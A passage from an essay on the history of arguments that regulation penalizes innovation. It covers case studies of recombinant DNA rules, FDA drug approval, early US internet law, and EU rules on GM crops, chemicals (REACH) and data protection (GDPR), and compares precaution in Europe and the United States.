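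Case studies have no control group, though, so we cannot know what the Congress of 1977 would have done without talk of lost cures. The cases of recombinant DNA, drug approval and the early internet are also well known partly because the innovation argument prevailed in them, so they cannot show how often it succeeds. They are more useful for finding out what else was happening at the time, such as new evidence, heavy lobbying or a rewritten bill.

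### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1978

To make recombinant DNA, scientists join pieces of genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus linked to tumors in hamsters, with other DNA and insert it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist phoned to object, and Berg postponed the insertion. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy that followed, tells the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

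New enzymes soon made gene splicing much easier. In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked scientists everywhere to hold off voluntarily on experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that linked DNA from animal viruses to other DNA. It asked for this precaution without evidence that such work had harmed anyone.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume gene-splicing research. They agreed that most work could go ahead if laboratories matched their safety measures to the estimated risk. The measures included sealed facilities and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. One of them, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, had worried aloud about the proposals "crystallizing into legislation". In June 1976 NIH turned the agreement into guidelines,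 which at first bound only the researchers it funded.

The scientists had treated the danger as a technical problem for specialists, but outsiders soon took it up. Time's *Doomsday* describes how newspapers that had paid little attention before Asilomar ran scare headlines after it. Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing two months later. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". The city council imposed a moratorium in the summer of 1976 and asked a citizens' board to study the matter. In February 1977, on the board's advice, it let the research resume under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. This is close to what Baumgartner and Jones would predict, since a frightening image of the technology brought the issue to venues that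 had never dealt with molecular biology.

Other towns and states began to consider rules, and many researchers responded by using the patchwork frame to ask Congress for one set of national standards. NIH staff drafted the first bill mainly to override local rules, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. By the spring of 1977, the Environmental Law Reporter described a near-consensus that some federal law would pass.

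Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, went much further than the scientists wanted. It would have created an 11-member national commission to license and inspect laboratories, and six of the members had to be people who had never worked in biological research. Violators would have faced fines of up to $10,000 a day. A rival House bill would have left the rules to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare.

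*Legislating the Laboratories*, by the New York Times reporter Walter Sullivan, counted 277 participants at two research conferences who signed protests that summer. One group of signers found "no indication of actual danger" and warned that the rules could deprive society of improvements in health, farming and industry. *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, by Fields, reported that more than two dozen scientific organizations agreed on a common set of principles. The organizations wanted the department to hold the authority, local safety committees to do much of the work, and researchers to have substantial representation on those committees, but they did not ask Congress to drop the subject.

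Opponents of the bill argued that it would penalize innovation and threaten free inquiry. One liberal group, Americans for Democratic Action, compared it to the Soviet government's forcing of Trofim Lysenko's false theories on its geneticists. Sullivan thought the comparison questionable, because the American bills dealt with safety rather than scientific truth.

Critics of the research also disputed its promised benefits. Its defenders often cited the prospect that bacteria could make human insulin. A statement printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) argued that insulin from pigs suited most diabetics and that slaughterhouses could collect it more efficiently. Legislators who accepted this could conclude that delaying the research would do patients very little harm.

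Meanwhile the evidence had changed. About 50 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into a germ that caused epidemics. Some of those who had called for the moratorium in 1974 now thought they had exaggerated the danger. Berg was less willing to disown the warning. *An Absolute Good?*, published by Distillations, quotes him telling a television interviewer in March 1977 that speaking out had been right "in that time and place".

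The order of events helps separate the effect of this evidence from the effect of the lobbying. Most of the dates come from *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a Library of Congress brief by Johnson (1982).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1977 | House hearings open, and most observers expect a federal law |
| July 14, 1977 | The NIH director receives a report of the Falmouth finding |
| July 22, 1977 | A Senate committee files its report in favor of Kennedy's bill |
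| October 26, 1977 | Senator Robert Byrd has the bill set aside on the Senate calendar |
| November 1977 | Senators question California scientists who had cloned a gene with materials NIH had not yet certified |
| March and April 1978 | Two House committees report a different bill, H.R. 11192 |
| December 1978 | NIH issues looser guidelines, after Congress has ended its session without a floor vote on either bill |

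The new evidence cannot fully explain why Congress passed no law, because two House committees approved a bill eight months after Falmouth. The California episode should also have helped the bills' supporters, since it showed that scientists did not always follow their own rules.

The two chambers were stuck on whether federal rules should override local ones. *Red Tape and DNA*, Chira's June 1978 article in Harvard's student newspaper, reported that the House bill contained such a clause and the Senate bill did not. Kennedy wanted cities to be free to set stricter standards. Harvard, which had just been through the Cambridge moratorium, wanted federal rules to override local ones, and it withdrew its support from an early House bill when an amendment weakened the clause. It also helped found Friends of DNA, a lobbying group that sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. A House committee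 chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill. By June, Kennedy was rumored on Capitol Hill to be losing interest.

The innovation-penalty frame probably explains the retreat from Kennedy's commission better than it explains the absence of any law. Many scientists who used it still wanted federal legislation. Their patchwork frame had helped put a bill on the agenda, but supporters of regulation then could not agree on preemption. Members of Congress could also let the bills die without leaving the field unregulated, because federally funded laboratories already had to follow the NIH guidelines and most companies had chosen to follow them.

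New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 after biologists lobbied hard against it. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that Carey called the bill a restriction of academic freedom. The timing is consistent with the biologists' argument having worked, though Carey's stated reason may not have been his real one.

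Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that the outcome reflected the interests of governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public, not the resolution of technical problems. This argument has some merit, because biologists both supplied the reassuring evidence and lobbied against the bill, which makes their expertise hard to separate from their influence. The Falmouth finding was also narrower than the public's worry, since it covered one strain and one kind of harm. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, complained in 1978 that NIH was loosening its rules without a program to measure the risks.

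But about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so a finding about that strain covered most of the work. About three decades later, the National Library of Medicine reported that no such research had accidentally produced a new epidemic germ. That record supports the scientists who thought the danger was small. It is weaker evidence that rules were unnecessary, because the laboratories worked under rules the whole time.

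Foreign competition seems to have mattered less in 1977 than it did later. The scientists' protests focused on medical benefits, bureaucracy and freedom, and the rival that most annoyed Harvard's researchers was a California laboratory that had made a discovery they thought they could have pursued without the moratorium. The competitiveness frame became more prominent as companies moved into the field. A later National Academies book reports industry leaders' warnings that burdensome rules would let foreign biotechnology firms overtake American ones, but by then the main fight over a recombinant DNA law had been over for years.

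### Drug approval, 1962 to 1992

In drug regulation the precautionary law came first, and critics used the innovation argument to try to undo it. Since 1938 American companies had had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove that it worked, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations".

The law owed a great deal to the thalidomide scandal. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices, and the reform bill was in trouble until news of thalidomide's effects on babies reached the American public in the summer of 1962. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had already kept the drug off the American market under the older law. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, so the new law's requirement that drugs be proven effective addressed a different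 problem.

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of that remedy in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and compared the estimate with the actual number. Introductions had fallen by more than half, and he attributed the whole gap to the law. He then asked whether the law had saved people from wasting money on useless drugs. If doctors had often mistakenly prescribed useless drugs before 1962, he reasoned, they would have stopped as they gained experience, but he found little sign of this in the sales figures. He concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

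Critics pointed out that drug introductions had started to fall before 1962, and that research also became less productive in Britain, which had no comparable efficacy law in the 1960s. Some of the decline therefore probably had other causes, such as the exhaustion of easy discoveries. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variation on an old medicine the same weight as a cure.

Peltzman's test for useless drugs has a more basic weakness. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing, which is why controlled trials are needed. When the FDA reviewed products approved under the old law, with help from the National Academy of Sciences, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. The new law did more good than Peltzman acknowledged, though this does not show that the good outweighed the delay.

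Around the same time, the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and found that Britain had more of the new ones and usually got them first. Critics of the FDA called this the "drug lag". The lag made the usually unseen harm of a rule visible, because an American doctor could name a medicine that patients in London were already taking.

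Defenders of the FDA had examples too. Britain allowed the heart drug practolol, which the United States never approved, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s after it damaged some patients' eyes. Representative Steven Symms of Idaho proposed repealing the efficacy requirement, but the proposal failed.

During the AIDS epidemic, activists took up the argument that companies had been making. In October 1988 they surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Unlike the companies, they had nothing to sell, and many were dying, so legislators could not easily dismiss them as commercial lobbyists. The FDA widened access to unapproved drugs for seriously ill patients. In 1992 it adopted a rule that let it approve some drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a change in immune cell counts, while companies continued their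 trials.

The activists still wanted proof that drugs worked, because patients needed effective drugs as well as quick access. In 1994 one of their organizations, the Treatment Action Group, urged the FDA to require a larger trial of the AIDS drug saquinavir before approving it.

Congress addressed the delay with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA agreed to use the money to hire reviewers and meet deadlines. By 1997 it was to act on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 percent of urgent ones within six. Typical approval times fell from roughly two years to roughly one over the decade, while the efficacy requirement stayed in place.

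Peltzman and Wardell had described a real harm, and their argument helped to make delay a political problem. The "drug lag" argument could support either a weaker standard of proof or a faster review, and Congress chose the faster review. The framing seems to have influenced which problem Congress addressed more than which remedy it chose. Funding for reviewers explains much of the increase in speed. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that approvals sped up as the FDA's review staff grew, whether taxpayers or companies paid for the staff.

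Carpenter also suggests why the standard survived. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the FDA's authority rested on its reputation for protecting the public, which owed much to Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide. Any politician who proposed to drop the efficacy rule had to argue against that reputation.

Faster review may also have made approved drugs less safe. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The study was observational, so the deadlines may not have caused the problems. Reviewers may have left the most difficult applications until last.

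### Internet policy, 1996 to 1998

Early internet policy is the case opponents of AI regulation cite most often. In the mid-1990s the internet was new to most legislators, few companies had much to lose, and both parties wanted credit for its growth.

The best-known law is Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996. A year earlier, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory message posted by a user. The court reasoned that because Prodigy had removed some offensive posts, it was responsible for the rest, like a newspaper publisher, which meant that a service that removed nothing would have been safer. Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment to reverse the ruling. Under the amendment, services would not be treated as the publishers of what their users post, and they could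 remove offensive material in good faith without becoming liable.

The text relies openly on the innovation-penalty frame. It credits the internet's growth to "a minimum of government regulation" and overrides inconsistent state laws. Cox and Wyden also presented the amendment as a way to protect children, because services would be free to remove pornography. The House adopted it by 420 votes to 4. The proposal appealed to both sides, so the lopsided vote is weak evidence that talk of innovation changed minds.

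But the same law also banned sending indecent material to minors online, a measure senators had backed 84 to 16. The Supreme Court struck down the main parts of that ban in 1997 because it restricted too much lawful speech among adults. Later that year, a federal appeals court read Section 230 broadly, protecting services even when they had been told about a harmful post. Judges therefore made much of what people now remember as Congress's decision to leave the internet alone, and the first ruling rested on free speech, not innovation.

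The Clinton administration set out its general approach in the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* in July 1997. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Others were that governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce and that any necessary rules should be predictable, minimal, consistent and simple. The Framework was a policy statement that created no legal rights, so its effect depended on what agencies and Congress did afterward.

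The innovation argument faced its clearest test on taxes, where it had organized opponents. Cox and Wyden proposed to stop states and cities from taxing internet access, arguing that thousands of local tax authorities could smother a young industry. Their argument combined the innovation-penalty and patchwork frames. Governors and mayors feared for their revenue. In October 1998, Congress passed a compromise, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out electronic commerce. States that already taxed access could continue, and a commission would study the wider question. Congress renewed the moratorium several times and made it permanent in 2016.

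The industry's arguments matched its interests, so it is impossible to tell from the record which of them moved Congress. The concessions do show that the innovation argument could not fully overcome opposition from people who stood to lose money. Separately from the act, online sellers benefited from a 1992 Supreme Court decision, in force until 2018, that barred a state from making a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. Any estimate of how much the moratorium helped online shopping grow has to separate its effect from that of the ruling.

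Evidence of harm could still lead to regulation. The Framework had left privacy largely to self-regulation but warned that the government might reconsider. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission reported that 89 percent of the children's websites it surveyed collected personal information, often without telling parents. Congress responded that October with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The act was part of the same spending law as the tax moratorium.

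Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, has cited the tax moratorium as a model for a pause in AI regulation, and supporters of the 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws made the same comparison. The comparison is accurate in one respect, because Congress, with support from both parties, did stop states from acting on a new technology before most of them had acted. But the 1998 act concerned a small class of taxes and left states free to regulate fraud, unsafe products and other harms, including online.

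## Three European laws that passed against the innovation argument

From the early 1990s, European companies and their allies in government warned that strict rules on genetically modified (GM) crops, chemicals and personal data would cost jobs and leave Europe behind the United States. The European Union adopted strict laws on all three anyway, but the warnings softened parts of the chemicals and data laws. The same arguments about crops, revived 25 years later, led to a partial exemption.

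Departments of the European Commission draft proposals for EU laws. The Council, made up of national ministers, and the elected European Parliament then usually have to agree on a text. An argument that persuades one of these bodies can fail to persuade another.

### GM crops and the 2001 directive

In the early 1980s the Commission held that gene splicing posed no special hazard and needed no special law. Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, explains why that view lost. Denmark and Germany began writing their own rules, which threatened the single market, so the EU needed one law for all member states. The Commission's environment department, by then responsible for environmental legislation on GM organisms, argued that the public mistrusted genetic engineering and that a shared precautionary law would help European biotechnology companies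 succeed. The companies disagreed but were too poorly organized to say so effectively. In the Parliament, a proposal for a five-year ban on selling some products failed by one vote.

A 1990 European directive required a risk assessment of each GM organism before anyone could release or sell it, while the United States relied on existing laws.

*The power of initiative* (Daviter, 2007) followed two decades of this dispute and found that the framing of biotechnology affected which officials and interest groups took part in writing the rules. *Framing Biotechnology Policy in the European Union* (Daviter, 2012) also links framing to disputes over jurisdiction between Commission departments. The research and industry departments have the better claim to draft the law if gene splicing is seen as a matter of research and industrial growth, while the environment department does if it is seen as releasing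 living organisms into fields. The departments probably influenced the framing too, since the one in charge of drafting can keep its preferred frame in use.

In 1993 a Commission white paper on competitiveness argued that strict biotechnology rules put Europe at a disadvantage against the United States and Japan, and the Commission set out to loosen the 1990 directive. Von Homeyer's *The Revision of the Direction on the Deliberate Release* says the Commission's president, Jacques Delors, and its industry commissioner, Martin Bangemann, favored this "competitiveness frame". A committee under the Commission's most senior official kept the departments in line. Patterson (1997), in *Regulating biotechnology in the European Union*, judged that it largely succeeded where earlier committees had failed, and attributed this to an arbiter with high-level political backing. Early drafts of the new directive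 dealt almost entirely with easing burdens on companies and researchers.

Then the Commission tried to approve a GM maize made by the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy. In June 1996, three months after the British government had acknowledged that mad cow disease (BSE) had probably infected people, France was the only country to support the maize in the Council. But the Council could reject a product only by unanimous vote, so the Commission approved the maize that December. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy promptly banned it. According to von Homeyer, most governments stopped regarding the approval procedure as legitimate. France, which had submitted the maize for approval, soon turned against some GM crops as well.

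The proposal that the Commission published in February 1998 combined the planned relief with stricter duties, such as monitoring crops after approval. Environment Commissioner Ritt Bjerregaard's personal staff apparently wrote the final draft, because the biotechnology unit in the environment department had sided with the industry and research departments. In June 1999, environment ministers halted new approvals until a stricter law was in place and informally agreed on their own text. With modest changes, that text became the 2001 directive, which required broader risk assessments, time limits on approvals and public registers of the places where GM crops grew. The Parliament also wanted rules on liability for damage and a ban on antibiotic-resistance genes, but got only weaker versions of both.

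Von Homeyer reports that the competitiveness frame remained dominant inside the Commission even as the Commission gave up its own proposal. Governments that wanted strict rules could hold up product approvals, and the others made concessions to get approvals moving again. This looks more like bargaining than persuasion, and it matches the kind of policy change Baumgartner and Jones described, which happens because a different body takes control of the policy.

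Public opposition may help explain why so many governments hardened their positions. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, notes that public controversies over GM food broke out in several countries at almost the same time in the later 1990s. Devos, Reheul and colleagues (2006), in *The interplay between societal concerns and the regulatory frame on GM crops*, conclude that this opposition helped shape the EU's rules. Greenpeace had begun a Europe-wide campaign in 1996, and it lobbied the Greek environment minister to propose the 1999 halt. The campaign, the maize decision and the fear of BSE all arrived within a year or so, so it is very hard to say how much each contributed.

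### Germany's turn after the BSE crisis

The same frames appeared within Germany. Boschert and Gill (2005), in *Germany's agri-biotechnology policy*, write that a discourse of innovation and international competitiveness dominated the policy in the 1990s, along with worry about Germany's appeal as a business location. Precaution was already a principle of German law, but officials read it narrowly. The institute that approved GM crops, which answered to the health ministry, wanted positive evidence of risk before restricting a crop. It also compared GM crops with intensive farming, so it accepted a GM crop that did no more environmental harm than ordinary maize sprayed with ordinary pesticides.

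The frame persisted in Germany after the 1998 election, which brought the Green Party into government with the Social Democrats. In 2000 the government was still negotiating with industry over a three-year program of large-scale GM planting.

The BSE crisis reached Germany at the end of 2000. The ministers of health and agriculture resigned, the government dropped the planting program, and a Green politician, Renate Künast, took over an agriculture ministry that now put consumer protection first. After the 2002 election, the government moved responsibility for GM crops from the health ministry to Künast's ministry, which assigned approvals to a new agency. Germany had always voted for GM products in the EU approvals committee during the 1990s, but from 2003 it abstained.

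The BSE crisis broadened the debate over GM crops. It provided no new evidence about them, because the disease had spread through cattle feed and had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Officials had been asking whether a GM plant was more dangerous than an ordinary one. Now they also asked what kind of farming consumers wanted and whether organic farmers could keep their fields free of GM pollen. These questions drew in people who had stayed out of an argument about toxicology. Even the main farmers' association moved toward the skeptics, for economic reasons.

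The law that followed in 2004 made growers liable for economic damage to neighboring non-GM fields even if they had followed all the planting rules. Opponents called it a "biotech prevention law". They had the votes to obstruct it in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. The Bundesrat proposed almost 100 changes, and the government split the bill in two so that the main part no longer needed the chamber's consent.

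The Green Party's presence in government is a good rival explanation, since regulators had suspended one GM maize on precautionary grounds in 2000, before the crisis. But the Greens had been in office for two years without displacing the innovation frame, so their presence alone cannot explain the timing. The German crisis cannot explain the EU directive, because ministers had settled its main elements in June 1999.

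### The return of the competitiveness frame

Gene editing reopened the dispute. Tools such as CRISPR, described in 2012, can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. Breeders had long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and the 2001 directive exempted plants made that way. It was unclear whether the exemption also covered edited plants.

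In January 2018 an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, Advocate General Michal Bobek, gave an opinion favorable to the exemption. On July 25 the Court ruled the other way. It exempted only methods with a long safety record, so edited plants had to go through the full GM procedure.

Like their predecessors in the 1990s, supporters of gene editing warned that research and companies would leave Europe. They also argued that many edited plants are identical to ones that nature or ordinary breeding could produce. In Chong and Druckman's formula, the first argument is meant to increase the *weight* legislators give innovation against safety, while the second is meant to change the *value* they put on the danger, so someone who cares only about safety can accept it.

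In 2019 the Council asked the Commission to study the problem, and in 2021 the Commission replied that different rules for similar products with similar risks might not be justified. It proposed a new law in July 2023. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2025, and the law passed on June 17, 2026. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) gives its number as Regulation 2026/1388.

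The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes two categories of plants. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced, and regulators will treat them like conventional plants once they have verified their status. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and stay under the GM rules. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, the Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides could never be NGT-1. Most of the GM crops that Europeans fought over in the 1990s had these traits. The rules will apply two years after the law enters into force.

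Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through the Parliament, said that members had "chosen innovation, competitiveness, and food security". Critics answered with the precaution and capture frames. In a statement published by EUbusiness as *New GMOs* (2026), some accused the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The complaint is partly about patents, since small breeders fear that large companies will own the edited traits. Regnault-Roger and colleagues list patents among the reform's unresolved problems, and note that the EU still has no equivalent route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

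Changes in the technology and in the evidence about it help explain this victory, and anxiety about food supplies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may have contributed. The competitiveness frame is not enough to explain it, because the Commission had used that frame constantly since 1993 and the law had not loosened. A shift to the right in the 2024 European elections is a weaker explanation, because the previous Parliament had already backed a version of the law that February, by 307 votes to 263.

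### REACH, 2001 to 2006

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) was meant to close a gap in existing law. Since 1981, European companies had been required to test new chemicals before selling them, but the roughly 100,000 chemicals already on sale were exempt, and these made up more than 99 percent of the volume on the market. If officials suspected that one of them was harmful, they had to gather the proof themselves. From 1993 they selected about 140 for priority assessment, and by 2001 they had finished assessing very few.

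In a white paper of February 2001, the Commission proposed shifting the burden of proof to companies. They would have to register, with safety data, every chemical they made or imported in quantities of a tonne or more a year, or stop selling it. The most dangerous chemicals would need specific permission. This is close to the strong precautionary principle that Sachs defends, because the seller has to supply the evidence.

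Supporters also argued that the law would help innovation. Companies had a reason to keep using old, untested chemicals, because they had to pay for tests on a new one once they made more than 10 kilograms of it a year. Raising that threshold to a tonne would remove part of the penalty on new products.

Industry based its case on forecasts. The consultants Arthur D. Little, hired by the main German industry federation, published three scenarios in 2002 called Clouds, Storm and Hurricane. The mildest projected a loss of about 150,000 jobs in Germany, and the worst a loss of 2.35 million. The larger figures depended on the assumption that many chemicals would vanish from the market and that the manufacturers who used them would move production abroad. Economists whom the German environment agency brought together in early 2003 criticized the method. In October 2003 the Commission estimated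 the direct cost to the chemical industry at €2.3 billion over 11 years, or roughly €200 million a year, for an industry with annual sales of more than €500 billion.

These figures are estimates for different versions of the law. The Commission published a full draft in May 2003 and received more than 6,000 comments, many from industry. On September 20 Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, wrote to the Commission's president that the plan was too bureaucratic and would hurt European competitiveness. Five weeks later the Commission issued a much lighter proposal, which it calculated had direct costs about 80 percent lower than the May draft's.

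The consultation had closed in July, and officials were probably already rewriting the draft when the letter came, so the letter may not deserve all the credit it often gets for this retreat. It mattered at least as a warning that the Council's three largest members might reject a strict text. That autumn governments also handed the proposal to their industry and economics ministers, who meet as the Competitiveness Council, instead of their environment ministers. In the GM dispute, by contrast, control had passed to environment ministers, and the text became stricter.

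| Issue | Stricter version | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Polymers, the long molecules in plastics | The May 2003 draft covered some of them | No registration, though the chemicals they are made from usually need it |
| Chemicals made in amounts of 1 to 10 tonnes | The October 2003 proposal required a basic set of safety tests for all of them | Full basic tests only for new chemicals and for old ones likely to be hazardous |
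| The most dangerous chemicals | The Parliament voted in 2005 to allow them only where no safer substitute existed | Companies can keep using some of them if they control the risk adequately, but must plan a switch if a substitute exists |

The adopted law kept the main principle that a chemical without data has no access to the market, and it is explicitly based on the precautionary principle. The Parliament approved the final text in December 2006 by 529 votes to 98.

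Supporters also lobbied hard. The environmental group WWF tested the blood of 39 members of the European Parliament and found dozens of industrial chemicals, including some that governments had banned years earlier. The tests did not show that the chemicals had made anyone ill, but they shifted the debate from registration thresholds to the chemicals in legislators' own bodies.

REACH passed without an accident comparable to thalidomide or BSE. The Commission's control of the agenda explains its passage better than any focusing event does, as it did for the later EU proposals that Dür and colleagues studied. The failure of the old system also made it awkward to defend doing nothing, and most industry lobbyists asked for a cheaper REACH instead of no REACH. The forecasts of lost jobs seem to have influenced the law's terms but to have had hardly any effect on whether it passed. Economists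 have tried to measure whether the adopted law then reduced innovation in Europe.

### The GDPR, 2012 to 2016

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced a 1995 directive that each country had written into law differently. In January 2012 the Commission proposed a single regulation for the whole EU. It would let people obtain and delete the data that companies held about them, require companies to report leaks, and allow regulators to fine violators up to 2 percent of their worldwide revenue.

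Viviane Reding, the justice commissioner, used the patchwork frame to present the proposal to business, and claimed that replacing 27 laws with one would save companies about €2.3 billion a year. Her answer to the competitiveness frame was that the regulation would cover any company that offered goods or services to people in the EU, so American firms could not avoid it by staying in the United States.

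Opponents replied that the rules would burden small firms, undermine the advertising that pays for free services and obstruct trade in data. The British government calculated that the proposal would cost British business more than it saved. ECIPE, a think tank in Brussels, warned in a 2013 study for the US Chamber of Commerce that a serious disruption of data flows could cost the EU up to 1.3 percent of its output.

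The lobbying was unusually visible. Members of the Parliament's civil liberties committee proposed more than 3,000 amendments, and other committees brought the total to almost 4,000. The activist website LobbyPlag showed that some members had copied passages word for word from papers by Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce. Supporters of privacy also wrote many amendments, and most amendments failed, so the total does not measure industry's influence. But the committee could not work through them in time and postponed its vote several times in spring 2013.

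In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from American internet companies, including data about Europeans. In October the committee approved a strict version of the regulation by 49 votes to 1. The full Parliament approved it in March 2014, by 621 to 10.

The history of one clause shows the effect of Snowden's disclosures separately from other influences. A Commission draft that leaked in late 2011 would have stopped companies from handing Europeans' data to foreign courts and agencies without a European regulator's approval. The Commission dropped the clause from its January 2012 proposal under pressure from American officials. The Parliament's committee restored it four months after Snowden revealed the surveillance it was aimed at, while the parties, the companies and most of the legislators were the same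 as before. The final law includes a weaker form of the clause as Article 48.

The political scientist Agustín Rossi went further in a 2018 article, arguing that the disclosures saved the GDPR as a whole. That is plausible for the Parliament, where the innovation-penalty frame had been gaining ground until June 2013, but less so for the governments. EU leaders still declined to set a 2014 deadline at a summit that October, the same week Germany accused the United States of tapping Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, and the Council did not agree on its position until June 2015.

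The law would probably have passed in some form without Snowden. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, makes the protection of personal data a right, and many companies wanted a single set of rules. The disclosures more likely affected how strict the law was. The maximum fine rose from 2 to 4 percent of revenue, although other provisions became looser. Companies have 72 hours to report a leak instead of the 24 the Commission first proposed, and firms with fewer than 250 employees are exempt from some record-keeping. Parliament gave final approval on April 14, 2016. Austria, the only government to vote against the law in the Council, objected that parts of it were weaker than the rules it replaced.

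### Is Europe more precautionary than the United States?

Cases like these have given Europe a reputation for precaution and the United States a reputation for taking risks. The best-known account of how this happened is *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) by David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, which develops the argument of his 2003 paper *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States*. Vogel found that from about 1960 to 1990 the United States usually had the stricter rules on health, safety and the environment. It restricted the pesticide DDT early and in 1978 banned most aerosol sprays that damage the ozone layer. From around 1990 the pattern reversed, and Europe took the lead on GM food, hormones in beef, chemicals and climate change.

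Vogel attributes the reversal to changes in public pressure, in which politicians held power and in how officials treated scientific uncertainty. American voters became less worried about such risks while European voters became more worried, and Republicans turned against new regulation. American courts and agencies began to demand firmer scientific evidence, while the EU wrote precaution into its treaties. If Vogel is right, precaution is not a fixed part of either culture, and a frame that fails in Washington in one decade could succeed there in another.

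Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke, and colleagues doubted that famous cases could settle the matter. Their book *The Reality of Precaution* (2011) compares Europe and the United States on many subjects. For the statistical part, researchers drew 100 risks at random from a list of almost 3,000 that governments or scholars had discussed, and judged which side regulated each more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004. On average they found no significant difference. Europe became modestly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, which gives Vogel some support, but for most risks the relative position of the two sides never changed.

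A made-up example shows how honest research could produce both findings. Suppose there are 1,000 risks, and Europe and the United States are each stricter on an equal number of them. Suppose also that a case is more likely to become famous when Europe is stricter, because American exporters complain and their government threatens a trade dispute.

| | All risks | Chance of becoming famous | Famous cases |
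|---|---|---|---|
| Europe stricter | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| United States stricter | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Equally strict | 800 | 1% | 8 |

Someone who studies the 43 famous cases will find Europe stricter in 30 of them, even though Europe and the United States are equally strict overall. The real percentages are unknown, but some cases of American strictness are rarely cited. The United States long refused blood from donors who had lived in Britain during the BSE epidemic, and it bans most cheese made from raw milk and aged for less than 60 days. It also set limits on fine soot particles in the air about a decade before the EU did.

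The random sample also has weaknesses. It counts an obscure solvent as heavily as GM food, so it describes risks in general rather than the disputes that matter most to voters or investors. With only 100 risks, it could easily show Europe as stricter on anything from 40 to 60 percent of them, even if the true share were half. The data end in 2004, before the adoption of REACH, and cover dangers to health, safety and the environment, so they have little bearing on privacy or the internet.

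Comparing the GDPR with Section 230, or REACH with the failed American bills on gene splicing, would repeat the selection problem on a smaller scale. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 also protected young internet companies. It shields hosting services from liability for illegal material they do not know about, and bars governments from making them monitor everything their users post. In 2016 the US Congress, with large majorities in both parties, rewrote the country's chemicals law. Since then the Environmental Protection Agency has had to rule on the safety of each new chemical before a company can sell it.

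## Whether regulation costs innovation

REACH and the GDPR have been in force long enough for economists to check earlier warnings that they would harm innovation. Any estimate of lost innovation compares what happened after a rule with what would have happened without it. Economists can't observe what would have happened, so they infer it from a comparison, much as Peltzman did when he estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 law.

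| What economists compare | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same market before and after a rule | Phone apps before and after the GDPR | Other things changed at the same time |
| A regulated place and an unregulated one, before and after | Venture deals in the EU and the United States | The rule may affect the unregulated place too |
| Firms on either side of a size threshold | French firms with 49 and 50 employees | The result may not apply to other kinds of rule |
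| Firms' own reports of the effect | German business surveys | Firms that dislike a rule may exaggerate its cost |

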